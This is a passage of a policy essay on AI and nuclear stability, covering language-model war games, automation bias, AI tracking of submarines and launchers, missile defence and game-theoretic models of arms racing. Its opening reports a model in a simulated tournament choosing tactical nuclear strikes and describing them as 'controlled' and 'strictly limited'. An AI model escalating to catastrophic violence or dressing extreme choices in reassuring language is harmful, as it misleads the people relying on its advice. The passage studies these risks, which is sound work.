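Some of the worst forecasting errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war, noting that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule then turned into strategic nuclear war. Gemini was right about GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but the approaching deadline changed how GPT-5.2 acted. A leader who received that forecast would probably have felt safer pressing on.

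The models were also predicting other language models. Chinese or Russian leaders would probably be harder to predict, because outsiders cannot fully observe their domestic rivals, private fears and advisers. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. It uses more concrete scenarios, including a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players. This should make the scenarios more realistic, but they still depend on people's assumptions about what the Chinese leadership wants.

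Even a model with a consistent bias could make leaders either more or less cautious, depending on what they asked it. Suppose a model exaggerates how readily governments use nuclear weapons. If American planners asked it how China would respond to the Hainan strike, it would overstate the risk and make them more reluctant to attack. If they asked whether China was about to launch, the same bias could strengthen the case for striking first. And if they asked what the United States should do, the model might recommend a nuclear option that they would not otherwise have considered.

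### Would people notice when the advice was wrong?

In all these experiments the model played the leader or gave an answer that nobody had to act on. In a real headquarters, a person would read the advice and decide whether to follow it. The main worry is automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as relying too much on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they should accept it.

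In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people lean too heavily on an algorithm's advice or dismiss it too quickly. The study covered 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared the first and final answers to detect both tendencies.

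The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The difficulty of the task and describing the adviser as highly competent also affected the results. If leaders follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it too much.

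Training may help people judge how far to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military education and experience with AI could explain this but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers taking a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how a president or a tired general would behave during a nuclear crisis.

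Improving the software does not automatically solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *m* the share of wrong advice that leaders accept and *r* the share of good advice that they reject. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice both lead to bad decisions, and leaders otherwise decide well, then

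share of bad decisions = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose that a mediocre adviser is wrong 10% of the time, and that leaders accept 20% of its mistakes and reject 5% of its good advice. They will make bad decisions 6.5% of the time. A better adviser is wrong only 2% of the time, but leaders have come to trust it, so they accept 90% of its mistakes and reject only 1% of its good advice. Bad decisions fall to 2.8%. However, leaders follow wrong advice almost as often as before, in 1.8% of all decisions instead of 2%.

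The better adviser is clearly preferable as long as its error rate stays low. If an unfamiliar crisis raised that rate to 20% and leaders trusted the adviser as much as before, they would follow wrong advice and decide badly 18% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Scharre's worry about systems that earn trust in peacetime and then fail in a crisis.

Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In a nuclear crisis, correct AI advice to show restraint would help only if leaders believed it.

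### Does polished writing create false confidence?

Kahn and colleagues note that AI systems often err by producing plausible but false output. Such errors are harder to spot than a blank screen or a nonsensical number. An AI's wording can also make an extreme choice sound moderate. When GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament, it described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets".

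Jensen and colleagues required a short rationale with every answer. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On the other 57%, the answers included rationales for at least two different courses of action. A leader who read only one of those rationales would have no way of knowing that another run might have produced a rationale for a different action.

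Staff could reduce this problem by running the model many times with different wording and showing leaders how much the answers varied. They could also ask it for the strongest case against each option, or how the other side might misread a planned move. These uses would be easiest in peacetime planning, when specialists have days to check the output. In the minutes before a launch decision, a leader might get only one summary.

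A model can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs would not prove that its advice was sound. Much would also depend on whether junior officers felt free to challenge that advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology will.

A more direct test would give the same simulated crisis to many teams of experienced officials, some with an AI adviser, some with a human analyst and some with neither. Researchers could plant errors in the advice and record how often each team escalated, asked for more information or changed its mind. This would measure how advice affects the people who receive it, although the teams would still know that nobody could die.

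## Could AI expose the weapons kept for retaliation?

Leaders can risk doubting a warning, or a machine's advice, as long as their country could absorb an attack and still retaliate. AI could weaken that second-strike capability by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile missile launchers and shoot down any missiles that survive a first strike. A state might be tempted to start a nuclear war if it believed it could do all this, or feel that it had to fire first if it feared its enemy could.

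### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining the ways states protect their nuclear weapons. According to their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, governments harden weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, move and hide them, and build more than an enemy is likely to destroy.

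Better missile guidance is the main reason hardened silos now offer less protection. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead's success was independent of the others, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about two at the 2017 odds. AI had little to do with this change, but the change makes AI more important because retaliation now depends more on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive only by hiding.

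Lieber and Press therefore oppose further cuts in nuclear weapons. Each missile a treaty removes leaves an attacker one fewer target, while the sensors and precise conventional weapons that threaten the remaining missiles keep improving. They want the United States to get better at counterforce. They admit this could set off arms races but expect a race anyway, because armed forces buy the same sensors and weapons for conventional war.

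In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for applying their argument to American missile submarines.

### Launchers on land

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that leave their bases in a crisis. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

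Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. But Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that searching for launchers is in many ways a proven use of AI. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably collect more data than analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of launchers, including some taken at parades in Beijing, could sort that data much faster. The Pentagon has worked on this for some time. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret project to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

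Faster processing helps an attacker because the area to search grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after a satellite sees it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres. But doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, which is why Winter-Levy lists driving faster among the cheap countermeasures.

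Lalwani describes other countermeasures, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. Launchers can also wait in tunnels or under bridges. Moving at night or under cloud will help less as radar satellites become more common, because radar works in both conditions. In a crisis, a government could also attack the satellites themselves, though that would be very provocative.

Li (2007), a Chinese analyst, reached a similarly mixed conclusion long before the present wave of AI. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* examined whether a proposed American space radar could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that it could track them persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures. But he also thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them. The radar technology is out of date, but his finding that neither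 government could be completely confident about whether the missiles would survive probably still holds, because netting and decoys remain cheap.

### Submarines at sea

Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and most light barely penetrate seawater. Navies mainly listen for them, and the ocean is noisy. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that nuclear-powered submarines have occasionally collided underwater. AI could help navies find them by picking out a faint, regular sound from the background, or by combining sonar with magnetic sensors, satellite radar and intercepted signals.

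Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects much more. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he suggests that radar satellites could spot the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and that lasers in orbit might detect even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. He concedes that both methods would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

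Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is much more sceptical. Of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explains that lasers and satellites would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. Quantum sensors would not fix the problems that limit detection today. He based his judgement of AI on unclassified work, so a secret breakthrough is possible, but it would still be subject to the physics he describes.

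An Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable" by the 2050s. Because the study tried to anticipate disruptive technologies over several decades, its forecast is harder to check than an estimate of what a particular sensor can detect.

Better software can reduce the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, but cannot remove it. Each false alarm ties up a ship, aircraft or drone. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that the same sensors are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast than across a distant ocean. He therefore expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

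The Cold War is a reason for caution about such forecasts. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of that period. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that there was such a period but says the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike. Sinking the submarines would still have left the Soviet missiles on land.

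### Would more data solve the problem?

The hopes for AI rest partly on the idea that enough sensors and computing power will eventually expose everything. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Geist rejects this idea, although he thinks AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe. Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

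Some of the data will be wrong, in some cases because the enemy planted it. An analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives to decide which readings to ignore, and more readings from the same doubtful sources can't provide one. More data also takes more computation to interpret, and the computation needed can grow faster than the available computing power. If each of 100 detected vehicles could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Software can't check them one by one, so it has to take shortcuts.

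Lin points out that this difficulty applies in full only to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer is often good enough. That qualification is fair for hunting tanks but less helpful for a disarming strike, because a nearly right answer may miss the few missiles that retaliate, and the defender will work hard to create one of the worst cases.

AI can also help a defender deceive an attacker. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. The attacker has to guess what the tricks are, while the defender knows its own launchers and can test its tricks against a simulated attacker.

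### The arithmetic of survival

Even excellent tracking may leave an attacker facing retaliation. Let *p* be the probability that an attack destroys any one weapon and *n* the number of weapons. If the outcomes are independent, then

chance of destroying all of them = *p*ⁿ

average number of survivors = *n* × (1 − *p*)

The probabilities and force sizes in this table are invented.

| Force | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all | Average survivors |
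|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even with a 95% chance of destroying each of the ten submarines, which would be an astonishing success rate, an attacker would face a 40% chance that at least one survived. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker could miss each submarine only about once in 1,000 attempts. For the 100 launchers, the limit would be about once in 10,000 attempts each. Their number protects the launchers even though each one is easier to find than a submarine.

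The calculation no longer holds if something can expose the whole force at once. An attacker might steal the plan for where every launcher will go, or discover that all the submarines of one class make the same identifiable sound. In the extreme case, either all 100 launchers survive or none do. Each still has a 95% chance of being lost, and the average number of survivors is still five. But the chance of losing them all rises from 0.6% to 95%, with a 5% chance that all 100 survive.

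Even a small risk shared by all the launchers matters. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has stolen the dispersal plan and can destroy every launcher, and the original odds hold otherwise, the chance of losing the whole force is about 10.5%, nearly 18 times the chance if launchers were lost independently. The defender can reduce this risk by using different hiding places, vehicles and communications for different units, but buying more identical launchers would barely help.

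Shared failures can also ruin the attack. If the same decoy fools the attacker's software everywhere, most of the retaliatory force may survive. As Winter-Levy notes, the attacker cannot rehearse the strike against the real targets. It therefore has no good way to learn beforehand which kind of shared failure it faces.

Experts disagree about whether one or two surviving weapons would be enough to deter an attack. Optimists often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS. Most academic specialists agree, because a single warhead could destroy a city. The rival view, damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters say that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and that an enemy will take American threats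 more seriously if it knows the United States could limit the damage. On that view, AI that never achieves a perfect strike can still be worth having, and it can still be frightening.

### What a missile shield adds

Missile defence is easier after a first strike because it has to stop only the missiles that survive. Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned American shield that would include interceptors in orbit. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American commanders see a key role for AI in the shield's command system.

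Return to the 100 launchers, each with one warhead and a 95% chance of being destroyed on the ground. Suppose that the shield then stops 80% of the warheads that get away. Each launcher now has a 99% chance of failing to retaliate, since

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.99

The shield raises the chance of no retaliation at all from 0.6% to 37%. Against a full attack of 1,000 warheads, it would let about 200 through, so it would be nearly useless as a defence against someone else's first strike. Other countries can therefore see it as a way to block retaliation after a first strike, even if its owner sincerely regards it as defensive.

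An 80% success rate is generous. The system would have perhaps half an hour to detect the missiles, track them and hit them in space, where they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Machine learning could predict their paths and help to separate real warheads from decoys. But it would need reliable data on Russian and Chinese decoys, and both governments have good reason to hide or falsify that data in their missile tests. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. If one submarine with 200 warheads survived, 40 would get through even at an 80% success rate.

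The cost of a US missile shield is uncertain. Trump put the price of Golden Dome at $175 billion in May 2025. Winter-Levy cites about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

### Could a large lead in AI make it affordable?

Pimpale thinks these obstacles are mainly financial and that AI could remove them by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the design work, testing and paperwork in aerospace and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. It could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles and decoys. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which would cause little fallout and might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands. He fears this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear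 weapons.

His figures support a weaker conclusion. He imagines a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, and says that defence would make sense if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold fall. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, before counting decoys and interceptors that miss.

Pimpale also examines the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of their spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the remaining costs, which include welding, materials and launch operations, would also have to shrink by 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that suppliers have the same kinds of white-collar costs. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it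 is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. A tenfold fall is therefore conceivable, but only if automation spreads through the whole supply chain.

For AI to expose these weapons, the rival would also have to do little to protect them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states adapt. Very rapid progress could leave one side's forces exposed for dangerous periods. Armed forces would still need time to test new systems and change their plans, and a rival could see a huge satellite constellation or missile shield being built.

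### What Moscow and Beijing fear, and what they have built

Winter-Levy points out, however, that other governments might not know if the United States began using better AI to analyse data it already collects. They would have to guess how much of their force was still hidden, and cautious planners would guess low. This uncertainty should discourage an American president from trying a disarming strike, but it can also convince a Chinese or Russian planner that one is possible.

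Russia and China have objected to the combination of these capabilities, not only to the shield. In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, they called Golden Dome deeply destabilising and complained that it ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons and encourages systems that destroy missiles before launch. Chen and Zhu similarly fear that AI could weaken belief in China's ability to retaliate. Diplomatic statements are partly propaganda, and both countries are building missile defences and sensors of their own. But both have also spent heavily on making their weapons able to survive an attack, and spending and construction are better evidence of concern than statements.

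China and Russia have created protected areas at sea, known as bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines guard their missile submarines. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, report that both countries have strengthened their undersea defences with fixed and mobile sensors, China in the South and East China Seas and Russia in the Arctic. These defences could stop American submarines from tracking Russia's. China is also building a network of sensors from the seabed to space, which Graham and Singer describe in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* as having five layers. The network is meant to find American and allied submarines across the western Pacific as well as defend China's own fleet.

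China has built silos and enlarged its arsenal. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that space-based defenses could not intercept.

Golden Dome cannot have caused most of this, because China was building its silo fields and Putin had unveiled Poseidon years before Trump ordered the shield. Both projects may be responses to earlier American missile defences and conventional weapons, and China may also want a larger arsenal for prestige or to coerce its neighbours. Still, these forces give China and Russia more ways to retaliate even if Golden Dome works better than expected.

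Pimpale expects frightened states to go further by relying more on launch under attack, threatening satellites or sabotaging the rival's AI development. Winter-Levy worries that these states might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which would make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. A government could take any of these steps because it thinks a disarming strike might become feasible before it can respond, even if such a strike is not feasible.

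### Whose deterrent is most exposed?

The answer depends on "whose submarines you're talking about, who's hunting them, and where" (Cote, 2019). The United States is the least exposed. Its silos are vulnerable, but its submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, and it keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's expansion of undersea power is arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. A denser Chinese sensor network could make parts of the western Pacific dangerous for American submarines, but they could patrol elsewhere.

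Russia is more exposed because American attack submarines can detect its missile submarines more easily and the territory of US allies lies close to the routes out of its ports. Its large arsenal and many mobile launchers make up for much of this. The number of US nuclear attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and in a war the US Navy would need them for many tasks besides tracking Russian missile submarines.

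China's deterrent is the most exposed of the three. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, its submarines operate in confined seas near American allies, and its silos are in known places. It also faces the United States, which has the best-documented surveillance and the most ambitious plans for missile defense. China's mobile launchers, decoys and new warheads make a successful American disarming strike very unlikely, and less likely with each year of construction. But Chinese leaders have more reason than American or Russian leaders to worry that one hidden weakness, such as a compromised dispersal plan, could expose much of their force at once.

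## When does competition push states into unsafe choices?

A government that fears losing its retaliatory weapons may rush new software into service before testing is finished. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what its rivals do, and they face the same choice. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how governments that would all prefer to avoid an arms race can still end up in one. In a security dilemma, the measures that make one state safer make another less safe.

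States can rarely defend themselves without also gaining the means to threaten others. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Some military AI can also serve both purposes. Software that sorts satellite images can spot preparations for an attack, but it can also identify the other side's mobile missile launchers.

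### Should a state deter its rival or reassure it?

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two ways governments can end up at war by misreading each other. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, perhaps because they have offered compromises that look like weakness. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility, and the threats each makes to protect itself confirm the other's fears. Jervis associates the deterrence model with the Second World War and the spiral model with the First, but doubts that either war fits its model closely. Hitler, for example, would probably have fought even if he had understood his opponents.

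The models call for opposite policies. If China is looking for signs of weakness, slow American adoption of AI might encourage it to take risks. If China is mainly frightened, rapid American adoption might lead it to rush its own systems. Chinese purchases of AI for satellite surveillance are consistent with either motive. For this reason, Jervis thinks the argument is usually about a particular rival's intentions rather than which theory is correct.

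Intentions are hard to establish, and he thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume others can see that their motives are peaceful. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards China's border with North Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China understood it was not under threat. China intervened, and American leaders took this as proof of its hostility. Underestimating hostility can be just as harmful. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed needless fear had helped to cause the First World War.

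Richard Perle, who later became a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only have wasted money if it was not. But a peaceful rival might respond by building more weapons too, which could do much more harm than wasting money. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes spirals in which a state takes defensive measures even though it knows they also threaten others.

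### A game of restraint and rushing

A simple game shows when this pressure is strong enough to make governments careless. Suppose two nuclear powers each choose between restraint, which means testing a system thoroughly before fielding it, and rushing it into service. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have unreliable software. A side that shows restraint while the other rushes gets 1, because it may have fallen behind.

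The outcome then depends on what a side gets if it rushes alone. If it gets 4, rushing is always the better choice. The side gets 4 instead of 3 against a rival that restrains, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that rushes. Both sides therefore rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained, a situation known as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If rushing alone pays only 2, neither side can gain by exploiting the other's restraint, but each may still rush out of fear. Jervis compares this kind of situation to a stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if they work together but go hungry if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains. Restraint is the better choice if

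3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 2, which is the same as *p* > 50%

A state needs far more trust in its rival if restraining alone could be disastrous. If the payoff from restraining alone is −7 instead of 1, because the state might lose its ability to retaliate, restraint is best only if the other side is more than 90% likely to restrain. Similarly, Jervis argues that hunters who will starve if they do not eat that day may chase the rabbit even if they prefer venison and trust their companions.

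Now suppose a state can retaliate whatever its rival does, so restraining alone is worth 2.5. If rushing alone is still worth 2, restraint is best whether or not the rival rushes, so the state doesn't need to trust its rival. But being able to retaliate makes less difference if rushing alone is worth 4.

| Situation | Payoff for restraining alone | Payoff for rushing alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
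| Rushing brings a real advantage | 1 | 4 | Always rush |
| Rushing is only a precaution | 1 | 2 | Restrain if the other side is more than 50% likely to |
| Retaliation is secure | 2.5 | 2 | Always restrain |
| Retaliation is secure, but rushing still brings an advantage | 2.5 | 4 | Restrain if the other side is less than 33% likely to |

In the last row, each side wants to rush if it expects the other to hold back, and to hold back if it expects the other to rush. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. States can still be tempted to get ahead even when a secure deterrent removes their fear of falling behind. For example, a country whose submarines are safe might still rush out software to find its rival's launchers.

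### Governments choose their own payoffs

Governments have to estimate the payoffs of competing and of holding back, and their estimates can be badly skewed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and it concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did. The argument for adopting military AI quickly has the same gap if a race is compared only with restraint by the West alone, and not with restraint by all sides.

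Admiral Correll claims that the first nation to harness AI fully will gain a possibly existential advantage. This implies that a state would gain a great deal by rushing alone and lose a great deal if only it held back. If Russian and Chinese leaders agree with him, they will behave as if they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the real advantage is small.

Talk of a race can also lower *p*. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. The public evidence of such a race is much stronger for conventional forces than for nuclear command. But a government that believes its rivals are already rushing has less reason to hold back, and if it rushes too, the description becomes more accurate.

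Jervis points out that rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a side that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose that a cheater gets 4 in each round until its rival notices, and that both sides then rush and get 2 in every later round. Let *k* be the number of rounds before the rival notices and *d* the probability that the competition continues after each round. Honest restraint pays at least as well as cheating if

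*d*ᵏ ≥ 50%

In a repeated-game model, the threat of retaliation can keep rivals from cutting safety measures only if the competition is likely enough to continue. If a rival notices a cut after one round, the chance of another round must be at least 50% each time. If noticing takes five rounds, that chance must be at least about 87%. A government can shorten the testing of warning software without anyone outside noticing, whereas a missile silo takes months to build and shows up on satellite images.

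Secrecy pushes states toward unsafe choices through mistrust and misperception. Acemoglu (2023), in a working paper on formal models of conflict, distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary does. A government might trust its rival's aims and still rush to respond because it mistook an ordinary software update for a new weapon.

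### Are states with secure deterrents more careful with AI?

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities until 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. This is similar to the conclusion in the third row of the table. Automation can offer speed and endurance but reduce reliability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little need to accept that tradeoff, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may be willing to.

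Horowitz suggests that this could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear operations. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, especially for nuclear missions. Russia considers its conventional forces inferior to America's and therefore relies more on nuclear weapons, which may explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate.

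Horowitz presents this as a theory and says there is too little evidence to test it, because states have only begun to bring AI into nuclear operations. The three largest nuclear powers fit it imperfectly. The United States has the most secure deterrent and appears cautious, as the theory predicts. But China, whose deterrent is the most exposed of the three, is on his list of states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, while Russia, which has a far larger arsenal than China, is not. A statement, or the lack of one, may be a poor guide to what a country is building, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

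Other influences could matter more than a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own officers, and Horowitz thinks they might welcome software that puts fewer people between them and a launch. A Chinese or Russian leader might therefore automate for domestic reasons even if the country's missiles were safe from attack. But armed forces generally want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, so they have reasons to resist rushing to automate.

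Horowitz thinks this resistance will vary over time. Early in a technology's life, people often trust it more than it deserves. After disappointments and accidents they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. Expectations match performance only later. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is strong enough for armed forces to deploy a system whose safety problems remain unsolved. Competition would do the most harm then, because it adds pressure to deploy when officers are least likely to object.

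If Horowitz is right, a state benefits from its rival's ability to retaliate. American software that exposed China's launchers would weaken China's confidence that it could retaliate, which could push it into hastily automating its own warning or launch procedures. Jervis records that some American analysts around 1960 thought the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if Soviet missiles were in hardened silos. He also acknowledges that a rival that feels safe is harder to coerce and may feel protected enough to act aggressively elsewhere. People who think Western restraint would embolden Russia and China have the same worry.

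### How racers trade safety for speed

The game above gives each side only two choices, but a government can decide how much testing to skip. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this decision for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model also applies to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad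 as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds the same amount to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

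(*s* × *e*)/*µ* = 1/*n*, which is the same as *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams that are bitter enemies and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. If *µ* is larger, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk falls.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas with *µ* = 2.

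| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a three-way race, halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster in every case tabulated. The most surprising result is that the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a close competitor has to cut its own safety precautions to stay ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

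The race in the model has a finish line and only one winner, but a country that fields good military warning software two years after its rival still benefits from it. A badly tested military AI system also endangers the country that owns it, even if that country is behind its rivals. Both differences should make governments more careful than the teams in the model. The model's assumptions are more realistic for a breakthrough that might let one side disarm the other, because being second could then be disastrous.

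The finding about secrecy is the least likely to apply to real states. Teams in the model do not know one another's capabilities, but they know the range of possibilities and make unbiased guesses. Real military planners often assume the worst, as some Chinese specialists have done about American tracking of mobile launchers. Accurate information could reduce the pressure to rush if it showed that a rival was further behind than they feared.

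### Two Cold War competitions

The United States and the Soviet Union remained hostile throughout the Cold War, but some of their weapons made the rivalry much more dangerous than others did. Jervis assesses military technology by whether it makes attacking easier than defending and whether rivals can tell weapons meant for protection from weapons meant for attack. Competition is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike.

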